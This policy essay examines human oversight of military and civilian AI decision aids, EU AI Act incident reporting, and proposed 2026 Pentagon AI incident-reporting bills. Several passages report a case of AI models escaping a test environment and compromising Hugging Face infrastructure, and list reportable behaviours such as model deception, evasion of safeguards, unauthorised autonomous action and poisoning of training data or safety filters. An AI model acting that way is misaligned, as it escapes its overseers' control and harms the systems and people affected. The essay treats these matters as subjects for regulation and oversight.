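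Ten hours seems little time to spend on avoiding an attack on the wrong person's home. A 20-second check doesn't verify a target, even if, as the military could argue, analysts with the right language skills and clearances are scarce and a target may move while someone reads the file. Those are reasons to approve fewer targets, or to review the most doubtful ones first.

### What experiments have found

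The two military cases cannot show how people would have decided without the machine. Experiments can, though their participants have far less at stake.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the described competence of the adviser also affected the results.

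This suggests that a short introduction to AI could leave some people too trusting, but doesn't prove it, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone in AI. Their participants were also members of the public, not air defence crews.

Expertise helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but not enough to prevent errors. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose.

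| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well, so an employer who checked only ordinary performance would not have noticed who could catch an error. Even the most experienced group, which had only five members, got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

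*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes an experiment on simulated decisions to kill. Participants judged whether images showed enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually reversed their decision.

Making it more work to disagree can add to the problem. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors.

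### Green's criticism and the reply

Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He says the policies therefore give flawed tools undeserved legitimacy, because an agency can answer any doubt about the software by pointing to the person who reviews its output. Green would first require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether the agency adopts the algorithm.

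The Pentagon required "positive human control" of weapons such as Patriot, but Hawley writes that nobody ever clearly defined the phrase and that it had little effect on development or operations. Officials felt that having someone at the console met the requirement. The Israeli military also cited the analyst's independent examination in response to concerns about Lavender. If the officers' account is true, that examination was often just a quick check of the target's sex.

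The reply to Green is that these failures come from badly organised oversight, and that limits on workload, better training and better interfaces can make oversight effective. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found some evidence for this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which tested interfaces on 199 people. Designs that made users think before accepting the AI's advice, for instance by having them decide before seeing it, reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. Users gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a buyer who relies on staff satisfaction could easily choose a less effective one.

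The reply shows that oversight can improve, but not that the oversight of any particular tool is good enough, and the later Patriot test is a reason not to assume it is. Green is therefore right about who should have to prove that oversight is adequate. His remedy of public review is harder to apply to secret targeting software, but an army could still test its reviewers and show the results to someone outside the unit that wants the tool.

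### When approval amounts to control

A person reviewing a machine's conclusion needs other information to check it against. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked a wider view of the airspace, and the officers who used Lavender reportedly did not have to look at the raw intelligence. Similarly, a recruiter reviewing a candidate's automated score needs to read the CV as well.

Reviewers also need time to use that information, which in practice means capping the number of cases each one handles. A manager who allows three minutes per file can expect at most 20 decisions an hour from each reviewer. If the software produces 200 names an hour, the manager needs at least ten reviewers or has to let names wait. Without a cap, reviewers have to keep up with the software by spending less time on each case.

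The system should take no action until the reviewer responds, and that response should have only one meaning. The order to ready the launchers did not meet this requirement. Rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. Reviewers should also know how the system tends to fail and practise on those failures.

Planting errors among a system's recommendations can test whether human review works, in targeting as in hiring. Suppose that 10% of the recommendations are wrong and that reviewers approve all the correct ones. If they catch half of the errors, about 5% of the approved recommendations will still be wrong. If they catch only one error in ten, about 9% will be wrong, which is little better than having no review.

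Some tasks cannot meet these conditions. The clearest example is defence against a mass missile attack, where people exercise control beforehand by deciding what the software may classify as a missile, which air corridors are safe for returning aircraft, and when to use the automatic mode. An operator may still catch an occasional mistake during the attack, but a rule that counts the operator's presence as approval of each shot misstates who made the decision.

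## Civilian AI incident reporting and military accident inquiries

Investigators reconstructed the Patriot shootdowns in detail because three airmen had died and their commanders needed to know why. Armed forces have run such inquiries for decades. Article 73 of the AI Act creates a comparable duty for civilian AI, but it covers different events and assigns the investigation to different parties.

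### What a provider must report

A provider of a high-risk system must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
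- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people in several member states. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

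Suppose an ambulance service uses AI to rank emergency calls, which is a listed high-risk use. The software gives a heart attack low priority, and the patient dies. The ambulance service must immediately inform the provider, then the authority. The provider must report as soon as it suspects that the ranking contributed to the death, and within ten days at most. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, and must notify the Commission whether or not it acts.

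The provider also has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before it tells the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence, but the provider, which has the most to lose from the failure, still gives the first account of it.

Nobody has had to file such a report yet. The Digital Omnibus kept Article 73's starting date of August 2026 but postponed the rules that make a system high-risk. In practice, reporting will therefore begin when those rules do, in December 2027 at the earliest, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

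The Omnibus changed who receives some of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, and providers of AI in very large online platforms and search engines, will usually report to the Commission's AI Office. The European Parliament and Council require the AI Office to pass the information promptly to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. If the provider's representative is in Ireland and the system injures someone in Poland, this provision requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but does not mention the Polish one.

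### How the Commission reads the duty

The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation announcement, *AI Act* (2025). Latvijas Banka still listed only the draft after the Omnibus took effect. Several passages in the draft end in blanks, so the final version could differ.

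The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a malfunction as the cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This applies even when a human decision comes between the malfunction and the harm. If software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm. A military version of this test would cover a strike that an officer approved based on a faulty recommendation.

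However, the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected use or unexpected user errors. Providers should rarely succeed in claiming that a doctor's failure to spot the mistake was unexpected, because Article 14 already requires them to account for automation bias in their designs.

The draft interprets several other parts of the definition narrowly. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, as when recruitment software excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The requirement of scale is hard to reconcile with another of the draft's examples, in which a credit-scoring system wrongly marks one person as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan. A disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, so a blackout that engineers repair the next day would probably not count, however many people it affected.

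Other laws reduce the duty further. AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, need an Article 73 report only for breaches of fundamental rights, so the misread scan would normally be reported to the medical device authorities instead. The draft applies the same limit to AI that helps run electricity, water and other essential services, because operators already report disruptions under separate EU directives. Article 73 would still cover, for example, software that cuts power to poorer districts first because it uses a proxy for household income. On this reading, the two-day deadline for infrastructure will seldom apply to the software that runs it.

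The draft is also out of date on machinery. It lists machinery among the products subject to Article 73, but the Omnibus has since moved machinery to a separate regime. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law, and those requirements must apply by August 2028.

### General-purpose and frontier models

The duty to report serious incidents already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not delay it, as the National Law Review notes. The EU's code of practice for these models is voluntary, but providers can follow it to show compliance with the Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code calls for updates every four weeks after the first report until the provider has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

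Two American states have their own rules for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority or the AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise |
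| EU code of practice | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |

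These rules cover some events in which nobody is hurt. The EU code covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. SB 53 covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. But SB 53 does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk, which would exclude most military uses from that category.

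An early case shows why these definitions matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) write in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. They argue that it was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

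### What American forces already investigate

The US military has no general category for AI incidents, but it investigates several kinds of event in which AI could play a part. The largest category is accidents, which the services call mishaps. Defense Department Instruction 6055.07 governs these inquiries and classifies each mishap by its cost or its worst injury. The department set the following thresholds in October 2019.

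| Class | Damage | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2.5 million or more, or a destroyed aircraft other than a small drone | Death or permanent total disability |
| B | $600,000 to just under $2.5 million | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital |
| C | $60,000 to just under $600,000 | Injury that costs at least a day's work |
| D | $25,000 to just under $60,000 | Less serious recordable injury |

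The class affects how senior the investigators are and how thorough the investigation is. This approach suits crewed aircraft better than cheap drones. If a faulty navigation model sends a $20,000 drone into a hillside and nobody is hurt, the loss falls below Class D, even if the army has 5,000 more drones with the same fault. Under the Commission's draft, the test is whether property can still serve its purpose, with a floor of 5% of its purchase price, so the loss of a cheap machine could be serious.

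Friendly fire has a stricter rule. The combatant commander, who is in charge of US operations in a region or field, must order a legal investigation of every case and may add a safety investigation. The Patriot shootdowns were friendly fire cases.

Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, requires commands to assess reports of civilian harm, including those from outside the military, and decide whether US operations more likely than not caused the harm. They must do so even when no one suspects a crime. A commander can order a fuller investigation if the facts remain unclear or someone may have broken the rules.

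In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker's car for a threat. The Air Force's inspector general found execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, but no violation of the law of war. An inquiry limited to war crimes could have stopped after finding no violation and missed the problems that a designer of targeting software would need to know about.

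Directive 2311.01 creates a separate reporting channel for suspected war crimes. Military personnel must report possible violations of the law of war through the chain of command or to another authority, such as a military lawyer or criminal investigator. If a commander finds the information credible, the report goes up to the combatant command, and an investigation follows. Cases of honest mistake may leave this channel quickly, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

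The civilian-harm system has lost much of its political support. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close its policy office for civilian harm and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained and advised commands. Congress had established the centre by statute, so the defense secretary could remove its staff but not repeal its mandate. Such cuts leave the written duty to assess harm in place but remove the people who know how to do it. They also weaken any plan to add AI to the assessments, which would need staff who could request the software's records and understand them.

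### Two inquiries into one crash

After a serious aircraft accident, the US military usually runs two inquiries. A safety board looks for causes so that the service can prevent another crash. A separate legal inquiry collects evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public.

Safety investigators can promise a witness confidentiality, which means the service may not use the witness's statement to punish anyone or to decide who pays for the damage. The promise does not protect a witness who lies. The safety board's deliberations are also confidential, but physical evidence is not, so flight data, photographs and maintenance records go to the legal inquiry. The legal investigators must interview the witnesses again, without promising confidentiality.

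A mechanic who forgot to tighten a bolt, for example, has good reason to say nothing in a disciplinary interview, and investigators may spend months looking for a design fault. If promised confidentiality, the mechanic can admit the mistake on the first day, and the service can check the same bolt on every other aircraft that night. The mechanic can still face punishment if the legal inquiry finds the error independently.

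American courts have accepted this reasoning. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), a pilot who was severely injured when he ejected after an engine failure sued the makers of his ejection equipment. The companies used the Freedom of Information Act to request confidential statements from the safety investigation. The Supreme Court held that the Air Force could withhold them.

Separating the two inquiries has drawbacks. Injured people and bereaved families may never see the most honest account of what happened, and a service can use confidentiality to hide its own failings as well as to protect a mechanic. The evidence that confidentiality makes witnesses more candid comes mostly from investigators' experience, since nobody can compare the same inquiry with and without the promise. But it is plausible that witnesses speak more openly when promised confidentiality, and because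 there is a second inquiry, that promise does not rule out accountability.

This protection is weakest where decision-support software is most likely to do harm. A pilot whose autopilot failed normally speaks to a safety board, but an intelligence officer who accepted a wrong target from a program normally faces a command investigation into civilian harm, which offers no comparable protection. If the officer admits that he approved the file in 20 seconds, the admission can be used against him.

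### Have AI regulators copied the separation?

None of the four civilian rules protects people or companies from having their reports used against them. Under Article 73, reports go to the same kind of authority that can restrict or withdraw the product, and the AI Office can fine the companies that report to it. Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive information from outsiders, but they do not stop a regulator from acting on the reports. California comes slightly closer to offering protection because its emergency office receives the reports while its attorney general seeks the penalties, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. But the emergency office may share them with other state agencies.

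The European Commission gives Article 73 several aims, including early warning, accountability and public trust. Research on other industries suggests that it is hard to achieve them all with one system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It compares their reporting systems on seven points: their goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident they cover, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals often require opposite choices. For instance, fines deter people from volunteering information to a regulator.

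Civil aviation assigns learning from mistakes and punishing them to different institutions. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. Accidents and crimes are not eligible.

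The case for protecting those who report incidents from punishment is weaker for companies than for individuals. A mechanic who admits a mistake risks their career, while a large developer can treat a fine as a business cost and might not report at all without the threat of one. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It therefore recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reports with reports from the public, and having an independent agency investigate the causes of significant incidents.

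A combination of mandatory and voluntary reporting seems right for AI too. Companies should be required to report deaths, and a regulator should be free to act on those reports. An engineer who notices that a safety test gave the wrong result could use a confidential channel run by a body that cannot impose fines. Wei and Heim also suggest separate systems for different goals.

More reporting channels also bring in more information. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that came from other sources. An army that took reports only from drone pilots would likewise miss what analysts, maintenance crews and software suppliers had seen.

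### What each side misses

Military categories describe outcomes, so a report can record a destroyed aircraft, a dead soldier or a damaged house without recording that a model's output contributed. The Defense Department's list of human factors does have a code for an automated system that creates an unsafe situation, which an investigator who suspects the software can use. But the code does not distinguish a trained model from an ordinary autopilot, and nobody could use it to find every case that involved one targeting program. In civilian-harm assessments, investigators may correctly find that officers misidentified a building but omit the software that suggested it.

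One fix would be to add a few compulsory questions to existing forms: whether the unit used AI, which version, what it recommended and whether the operator agreed. This would be cheaper than creating a new investigative body, but it would still depend on the unit keeping logs and investigators knowing what to ask for. Bills now before Congress would go further and require the Pentagon to collect information on AI incidents specifically.

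Article 73 has the opposite weakness. Its reporting duty is tied to the AI system but applies only after harm occurs. Wei and Heim distinguish four stages on the way to harm. For example, a military model trained without pictures of local ambulances is a hazard. An army that uses it in a city with those ambulances creates a dangerous situation. If the model marks an ambulance as a target and an analyst rejects it, that is a near miss. If the crew fires on the ambulance, that is a harm event. For a civilian system that went through the same stages, Article 73 would require a report only at the last one.

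In its draft, the European Commission interprets Article 73 as covering a widespread infringement only if it is also a serious incident. The Act's definition of a widespread infringement includes conduct that is "likely to harm" people, so a broader interpretation could have covered some near misses. The deployer's duty to suspend a risky system and inform the authority fills part of the gap, since it applies even if no one has been harmed. This works for obvious dangers, but less well for an error that looks trivial in one hospital and would alarm someone who knew that 30 hospitals had seen it.

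Military aviation handles incident reporting better than either Article 73 or the military's own rules on targeting. Its safety offices collect reports of hazards and near misses as well as crashes, and some of their programmes protect the identity of the person who reports. An analyst who catches a wrong target generally has no equivalent report to file.

### Reporting inside secret programmes

Armed forces have good reason not to publish every AI incident report, because the reports could reveal what their systems can do and how to deceive them. That risk is a much less convincing reason not to keep records, since the US military already investigates failures in some of its most secret equipment.

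In February 2008 a B-2 stealth bomber crashed on take-off from Guam. Moisture in its air-data sensors had distorted their calibration, and the flight computers, relying on the false readings, pitched the nose up too far. Both pilots ejected, but the aircraft, worth about $1.4 billion, was destroyed. The Air Force published the legal inquiry's findings on the cause without disclosing how the bomber avoids radar. The inquiry also found that some crews had learned two years earlier to heat the sensors dry before calibrating them, but that nobody had made this standard procedure. Near-miss reporting is meant to prevent such failures to pass on a known problem.

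US forces report nuclear weapons accidents under the code name "Broken Arrow", significant incidents under "Bent Spear" and lesser safety deficiencies, including faults that have harmed no one, under "Dull Sword". In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The weapons went without proper security for about 36 hours. Nobody was injured and nothing was damaged, so a reporting system based on cost and injury would not have recorded the event. The Air Force reported it up the chain of command as a Bent Spear and investigated.

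The public learned of the flight only because someone leaked it to the press. Classified reporting can therefore help a force correct itself without making it answerable to anyone outside. The Air Force removed several officers from their posts. The removals may have been deserved, but they would not encourage the next crew to report a mistake that nobody else had noticed.

A military force can account for every nuclear warhead, but it could not write a full report on every wrong suggestion from targeting software that produces hundreds a day. It could instead log rejected suggestions automatically, investigate a sample, and require a full report when the same error recurs or a wrong target gets past the first reviewer.

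Such reports would also have to reach the people who can correct the model, many of whom work for private suppliers. Restricting the reports to a force's own headquarters keeps them secure but leaves the fault uncorrected, so some of the supplier's engineers would need clearance to read them.

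## The 2026 proposals for AI incident reporting in the Pentagon

No US government programme comprehensively tracks AI incidents, according to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026), a law firm's briefing for defence contractors. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to start tracking them in the Pentagon. The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill would each establish reporting of AI failures in military work. Two separate Senate bills would require companies that supply the most capable models to report security breaches and worrying model behaviour. None of the proposals had become law by early December.

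### The House programme

H.R. 8800, the House version of the defence bill, would write its AI incident programme into title 10 of the US Code, the permanent law on the armed forces. A president could not then cancel it by memorandum, as Trump did with the 2024 framework. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft with official summaries, describes a programme to report, track, analyse and remediate AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. It would cover development, testing, procurement and operational use.

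According to Wiley Rein, that draft, which the subcommittee released in May, defines a "covered AI incident" to include an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm or could foreseeably do so, operates outside approved guardrails, or materially degrades performance. A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could, for example, affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour. If a supply program started sending fuel to the wrong bases, that would be an incident even if nobody was hurt. A flaw that let an outsider feed the program false inventory figures would be a vulnerability even before anyone exploited it.

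The draft uses an existing statute's definition of AI, which covers systems that make recommendations as well as those that make decisions. The programme would therefore include targeting aids, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

The draft does not define "harm", so it is unclear whether "unintended harm" covers civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and judged proportionate. If the Pentagon followed the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, it would exclude those deaths. This narrower reading seems more likely in a programme that the Pentagon runs itself.

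Troops, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected disclosures, and an official chosen by the defense secretary would manage the reporting programme. Wiley Rein finds it unclear who would be required to report, and mentions neither a deadline nor a penalty for failing to do so. Someone who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". The programme would also circulate lessons learned. It is closer to aviation's confidential channels than to Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which sends reports to an authority that can order a recall.

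The full committee kept the programme as section 1502 of the bill it reported on 15 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Section 1524 concerns the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. According to the subcommittee's summary, the updated policy must cover software that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, and must provide for auditability and rapid revalidation. Revalidation would make incident reports more useful, because a report of a serious error could lead the Pentagon to retest the tool before other units relied on it.

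The bill also has clauses on particular events, including one on the public release of an inspector general's findings about certain targeting operations and another on a report about the civilian-harm investigation relating to Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School. Legislators seem to expect that they will still have to request information about the most serious cases one at a time.

### The Senate repository

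The Senate committee's bill, S. 4784, would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House draft does not mention near misses explicitly and covers them only because its definition of an incident includes events that "could foreseeably" cause harm.

A repository is useful mainly for finding errors that recur across units, since each unit may have seen the error only once. The bill would also require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, which would let an analyst compare what the software had processed in each incident.

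But an officer who expects blame for a near miss has little reason to record it in a repository. The House programme's protected disclosures would address that problem, and the Senate's explicit category of near misses would make the House programme clearer, so negotiators could reasonably keep both provisions.

The repository is less certain to cover software that only gives advice, since many of the related clauses in S. 4784 concern autonomous weapons. If it excluded such software, the Pentagon would record a drone's near miss but could ignore a similar error by the program an officer used to decide where to send the drone.

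### Reports from the companies that supply the models

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power to enforce safety standards before Congress passes wider AI legislation. The bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to further conditions.

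These companies would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would certify at least every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior.

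The sponsors give different reasons for the bill. Banks told Vincent that adversaries are trying to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needs to be able to stop insider threats. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill's title reflects Banks's concern, but its provisions on model behaviour go well beyond spying. Vincent cites research in which models acting as military decision-makers tended to escalate quickly under time pressure. Commanders would want to know if a supplier found this tendency in a planning tool, even if no spying was involved.

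Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656. It has similar deadlines, and its definition of a "covered incident" is detailed. Companies would have 72 hours from discovery to report:

- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by a model itself;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain or influence sensitive information or systems, for instance through an insider;
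- a compromise of the software, hardware or data supply chain that could affect what the Pentagon receives;
- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, system prompts, safety filters and similar components.

They would have seven days to report material vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not previously disclosed to the Pentagon. Such behaviour includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. The secretary could add any other incident that required timely notice.

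| | House programme, May draft | Banks–Gillibrand bill | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors | Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more | Companies supplying a model that the secretary designates as "frontier" |
| Main subject | Harm, failures and weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI | Security of the company and its models; worrying behaviour | The same, with detailed categories |
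| Deadline | None that Wiley Rein mentions | 72 hours or 7 days | 72 hours or 7 days |
| Recipient | Programme run by an official the secretary chooses | Defense Department | Under secretary for research and engineering |

The seven-day period starts at different points in the two Senate bills. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, as Vincent describes it, it starts when the company discovers that an issue is material. A company could take months to reach that conclusion about a strange test result. Under S. 4656, the period starts when the company discovers behaviour that the Pentagon's guidance specifies or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material. This rule is better because a company cannot postpone its report by taking longer to decide whether the behaviour is material.

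S. 4656 would impose these duties through a contract clause. Its reporting section sets no fine, so a company that failed to report would presumably face the usual remedies for breach of contract, such as termination. New contracts would have to include the clause starting 30 days after enactment, but the Pentagon would have 90 days to issue guidance on what to report. Some companies could therefore be bound by the clause for two months before they received that guidance.

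S. 4656 would also require the secretary to notify Congress's armed services committees within seven days of receiving a company's initial report, or of the department discovering an incident itself. The committees could learn of a theft up to ten days after the company discovered it. They would also normally receive notice at least 15 days before the Pentagon first deployed a category of "high-consequence" AI, which includes software that recommends targets for lethal operations. In extraordinary circumstances, that notice could come up to 48 hours after deployment. These rules would give legislators information that the Pentagon now controls, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the incident reports.

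### A strike that an operator stops

Suppose a unit uses a targeting aid that labels vehicles in drone video. The software labels a minibus as hostile. The operator looks again, sees a family getting in, rejects the label and stops the strike. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

The event fits the House definition of an incident, because a false label in a targeting tool could foreseeably cause unintended harm. The definition covers what the AI could have caused, so the event counts even though the unit might argue that the system worked because the operator was there to catch such mistakes. The operator could report the error with some protection, but it is unclear whether the operator or anyone else would have to. If the unit later found that the software mislabelled most minibuses with loaded roof racks, it could also report a vulnerability.

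The Senate repository expressly covers near misses, so the stopped strike belongs there if the repository accepts cases involving advisory software. Someone in the unit would still have to submit the case.

The Banks–Gillibrand bill would apply only if the total value of the supplier's deals with the Pentagon met a threshold. Several of the biggest AI companies could qualify, since the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them in 2025. But the department might spend much less than those contracts allow, so it is uncertain whether the companies would meet the threshold. A specialist firm with a $40 million contract for the targeting aid would fall below it.

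A large supplier's seven-day period would also not start until the supplier knew about the minibus. The operator's discovery would not be enough if the unit kept the video on a classified network and told nobody outside. Once the supplier knew, it would have to decide whether one wrong label was a material vulnerability or worrying conduct. It could reasonably decide that the label was neither, because all image classifiers make some mistakes.

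Under S. 4656, the error would be reportable only if the secretary had designated the model as frontier AI, a category that covers general-purpose and other large-scale models. A small vision model would probably not qualify. The behaviour must also pose a significant risk to national security or to the department's operations, personnel or systems. This wording does not mention civilians, so a lawyer would have to argue that killing a family endangers an operation. If the supplier had already disclosed that the model often mislabels minibuses, the error would not be reportable as new behaviour.

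However, another provision of S. 4656 fits the case better. It requires the people accountable for high-consequence AI to have procedures, as appropriate, for referring anomalous outputs for further review. The operator could use such a procedure even if the supplier had no duty to report.

Article 73 would not require a report because the targeting aid is exclusively military. Even in a civilian system, the same kind of error would be a serious incident only if it led to harm.

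Changing the facts changes the duties, though not always in the way one might expect.

| | House programme | Senate repository | Banks–Gillibrand bill | S. 4656 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error; operator stops the strike | Covered, but perhaps no duty to report | Near miss, if advisory tools count | Only if the supplier is covered and the error is material | Doubtful | No |
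| An adversary poisoned the training data; operator stops the strike | Covered, same doubt | Near miss, same doubt | Probably within 72 hours, if the supplier is covered | Within 72 hours, if it is a frontier model | No |
| Ordinary error; the family dies | Covered, same doubt | Failure, same doubt | Same doubt as for the near miss | Still doubtful | No, because the use is military |

Under both company bills, the discovery that an adversary altered the data matters more for reporting than the family's deaths. A supplier could have a firm deadline for reporting sabotage but none for reporting a fatal mistake, though the Pentagon would still have to assess the deaths under its civilian-harm rules. This follows from the bills' emphasis on national security, and it means that neither bill can replace the House programme or the Senate repository as a way to learn from targeting errors.

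The company bills are much better suited to reporting failures outside the Pentagon. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, no soldier was present to report it. S. 4656 covers models that a contractor develops, apparently including versions the contractor has not supplied to the Pentagon, and lists unauthorised autonomous action as reportable behaviour. The House programme covers AI within the department, so it might miss such an event.

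### The contractors' objections

Wiley Rein, which advises government contractors, calls the House definitions "incredibly broad" because they extend beyond cyber incidents to undefined harms. If a tool like the one in the minibus example labels 300 vehicles a day and gets 2% wrong, it makes six mistakes a day, or about 2,200 a year. Each mistake that puts a civilian vehicle on a target list could be an incident. With dozens of units using the tool, officials would receive far more reports than they could investigate.

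A narrower definition would reduce the number of reports but could exclude the early errors that the programme is meant to find. The Pentagon could keep the broad definition if automatic logs were enough for routine errors. S. 4656 partly addresses this problem by requiring the Pentagon's guidance to include examples of reportable incidents and ways to decide what is material.

Wiley Rein's second concern is cost and delay. It expects that the House programme, particularly with whistleblower protections, could slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Contractors might also hesitate to share unfinished models if any weakness might have to be reported. This is a serious objection, because the Pentagon benefits from seeing a model's faults before the supplier has fixed them. But an exemption for all development and testing would be too wide, because some of the most worrying behaviour appears in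 tests and the Pentagon may already be using an earlier version of the same model.

The burden of the company bills depends partly on overlap with other rules. A company that lost a model's weights might have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours and, if it followed the EU's code of practice, the AI Office within five days. S. 4656 preserves other reporting duties and does not let one report satisfy them all. But defence contractors already have to report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, so that deadline would not be new to them. A quarterly certification is a modest burden for a company with $100 million in defence contracts. It would be much heavier for a small subcontractor, but the Banks–Gillibrand threshold would normally exclude such firms.

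Wiley Rein also warns that the House draft may protect contractors less than they hope. The Pentagon could not punish a company for a good-faith report alone, but it might still cancel the contract after its own tests confirmed the fault. The company might then conclude that it lost the contract because it reported the fault. S. 4656 requires the secretary to pass each report to the contracting officer, who manages the company's contract. The bill's reporting section protects secrets and legal privileges but does not protect a company from losing business because of what it reports.

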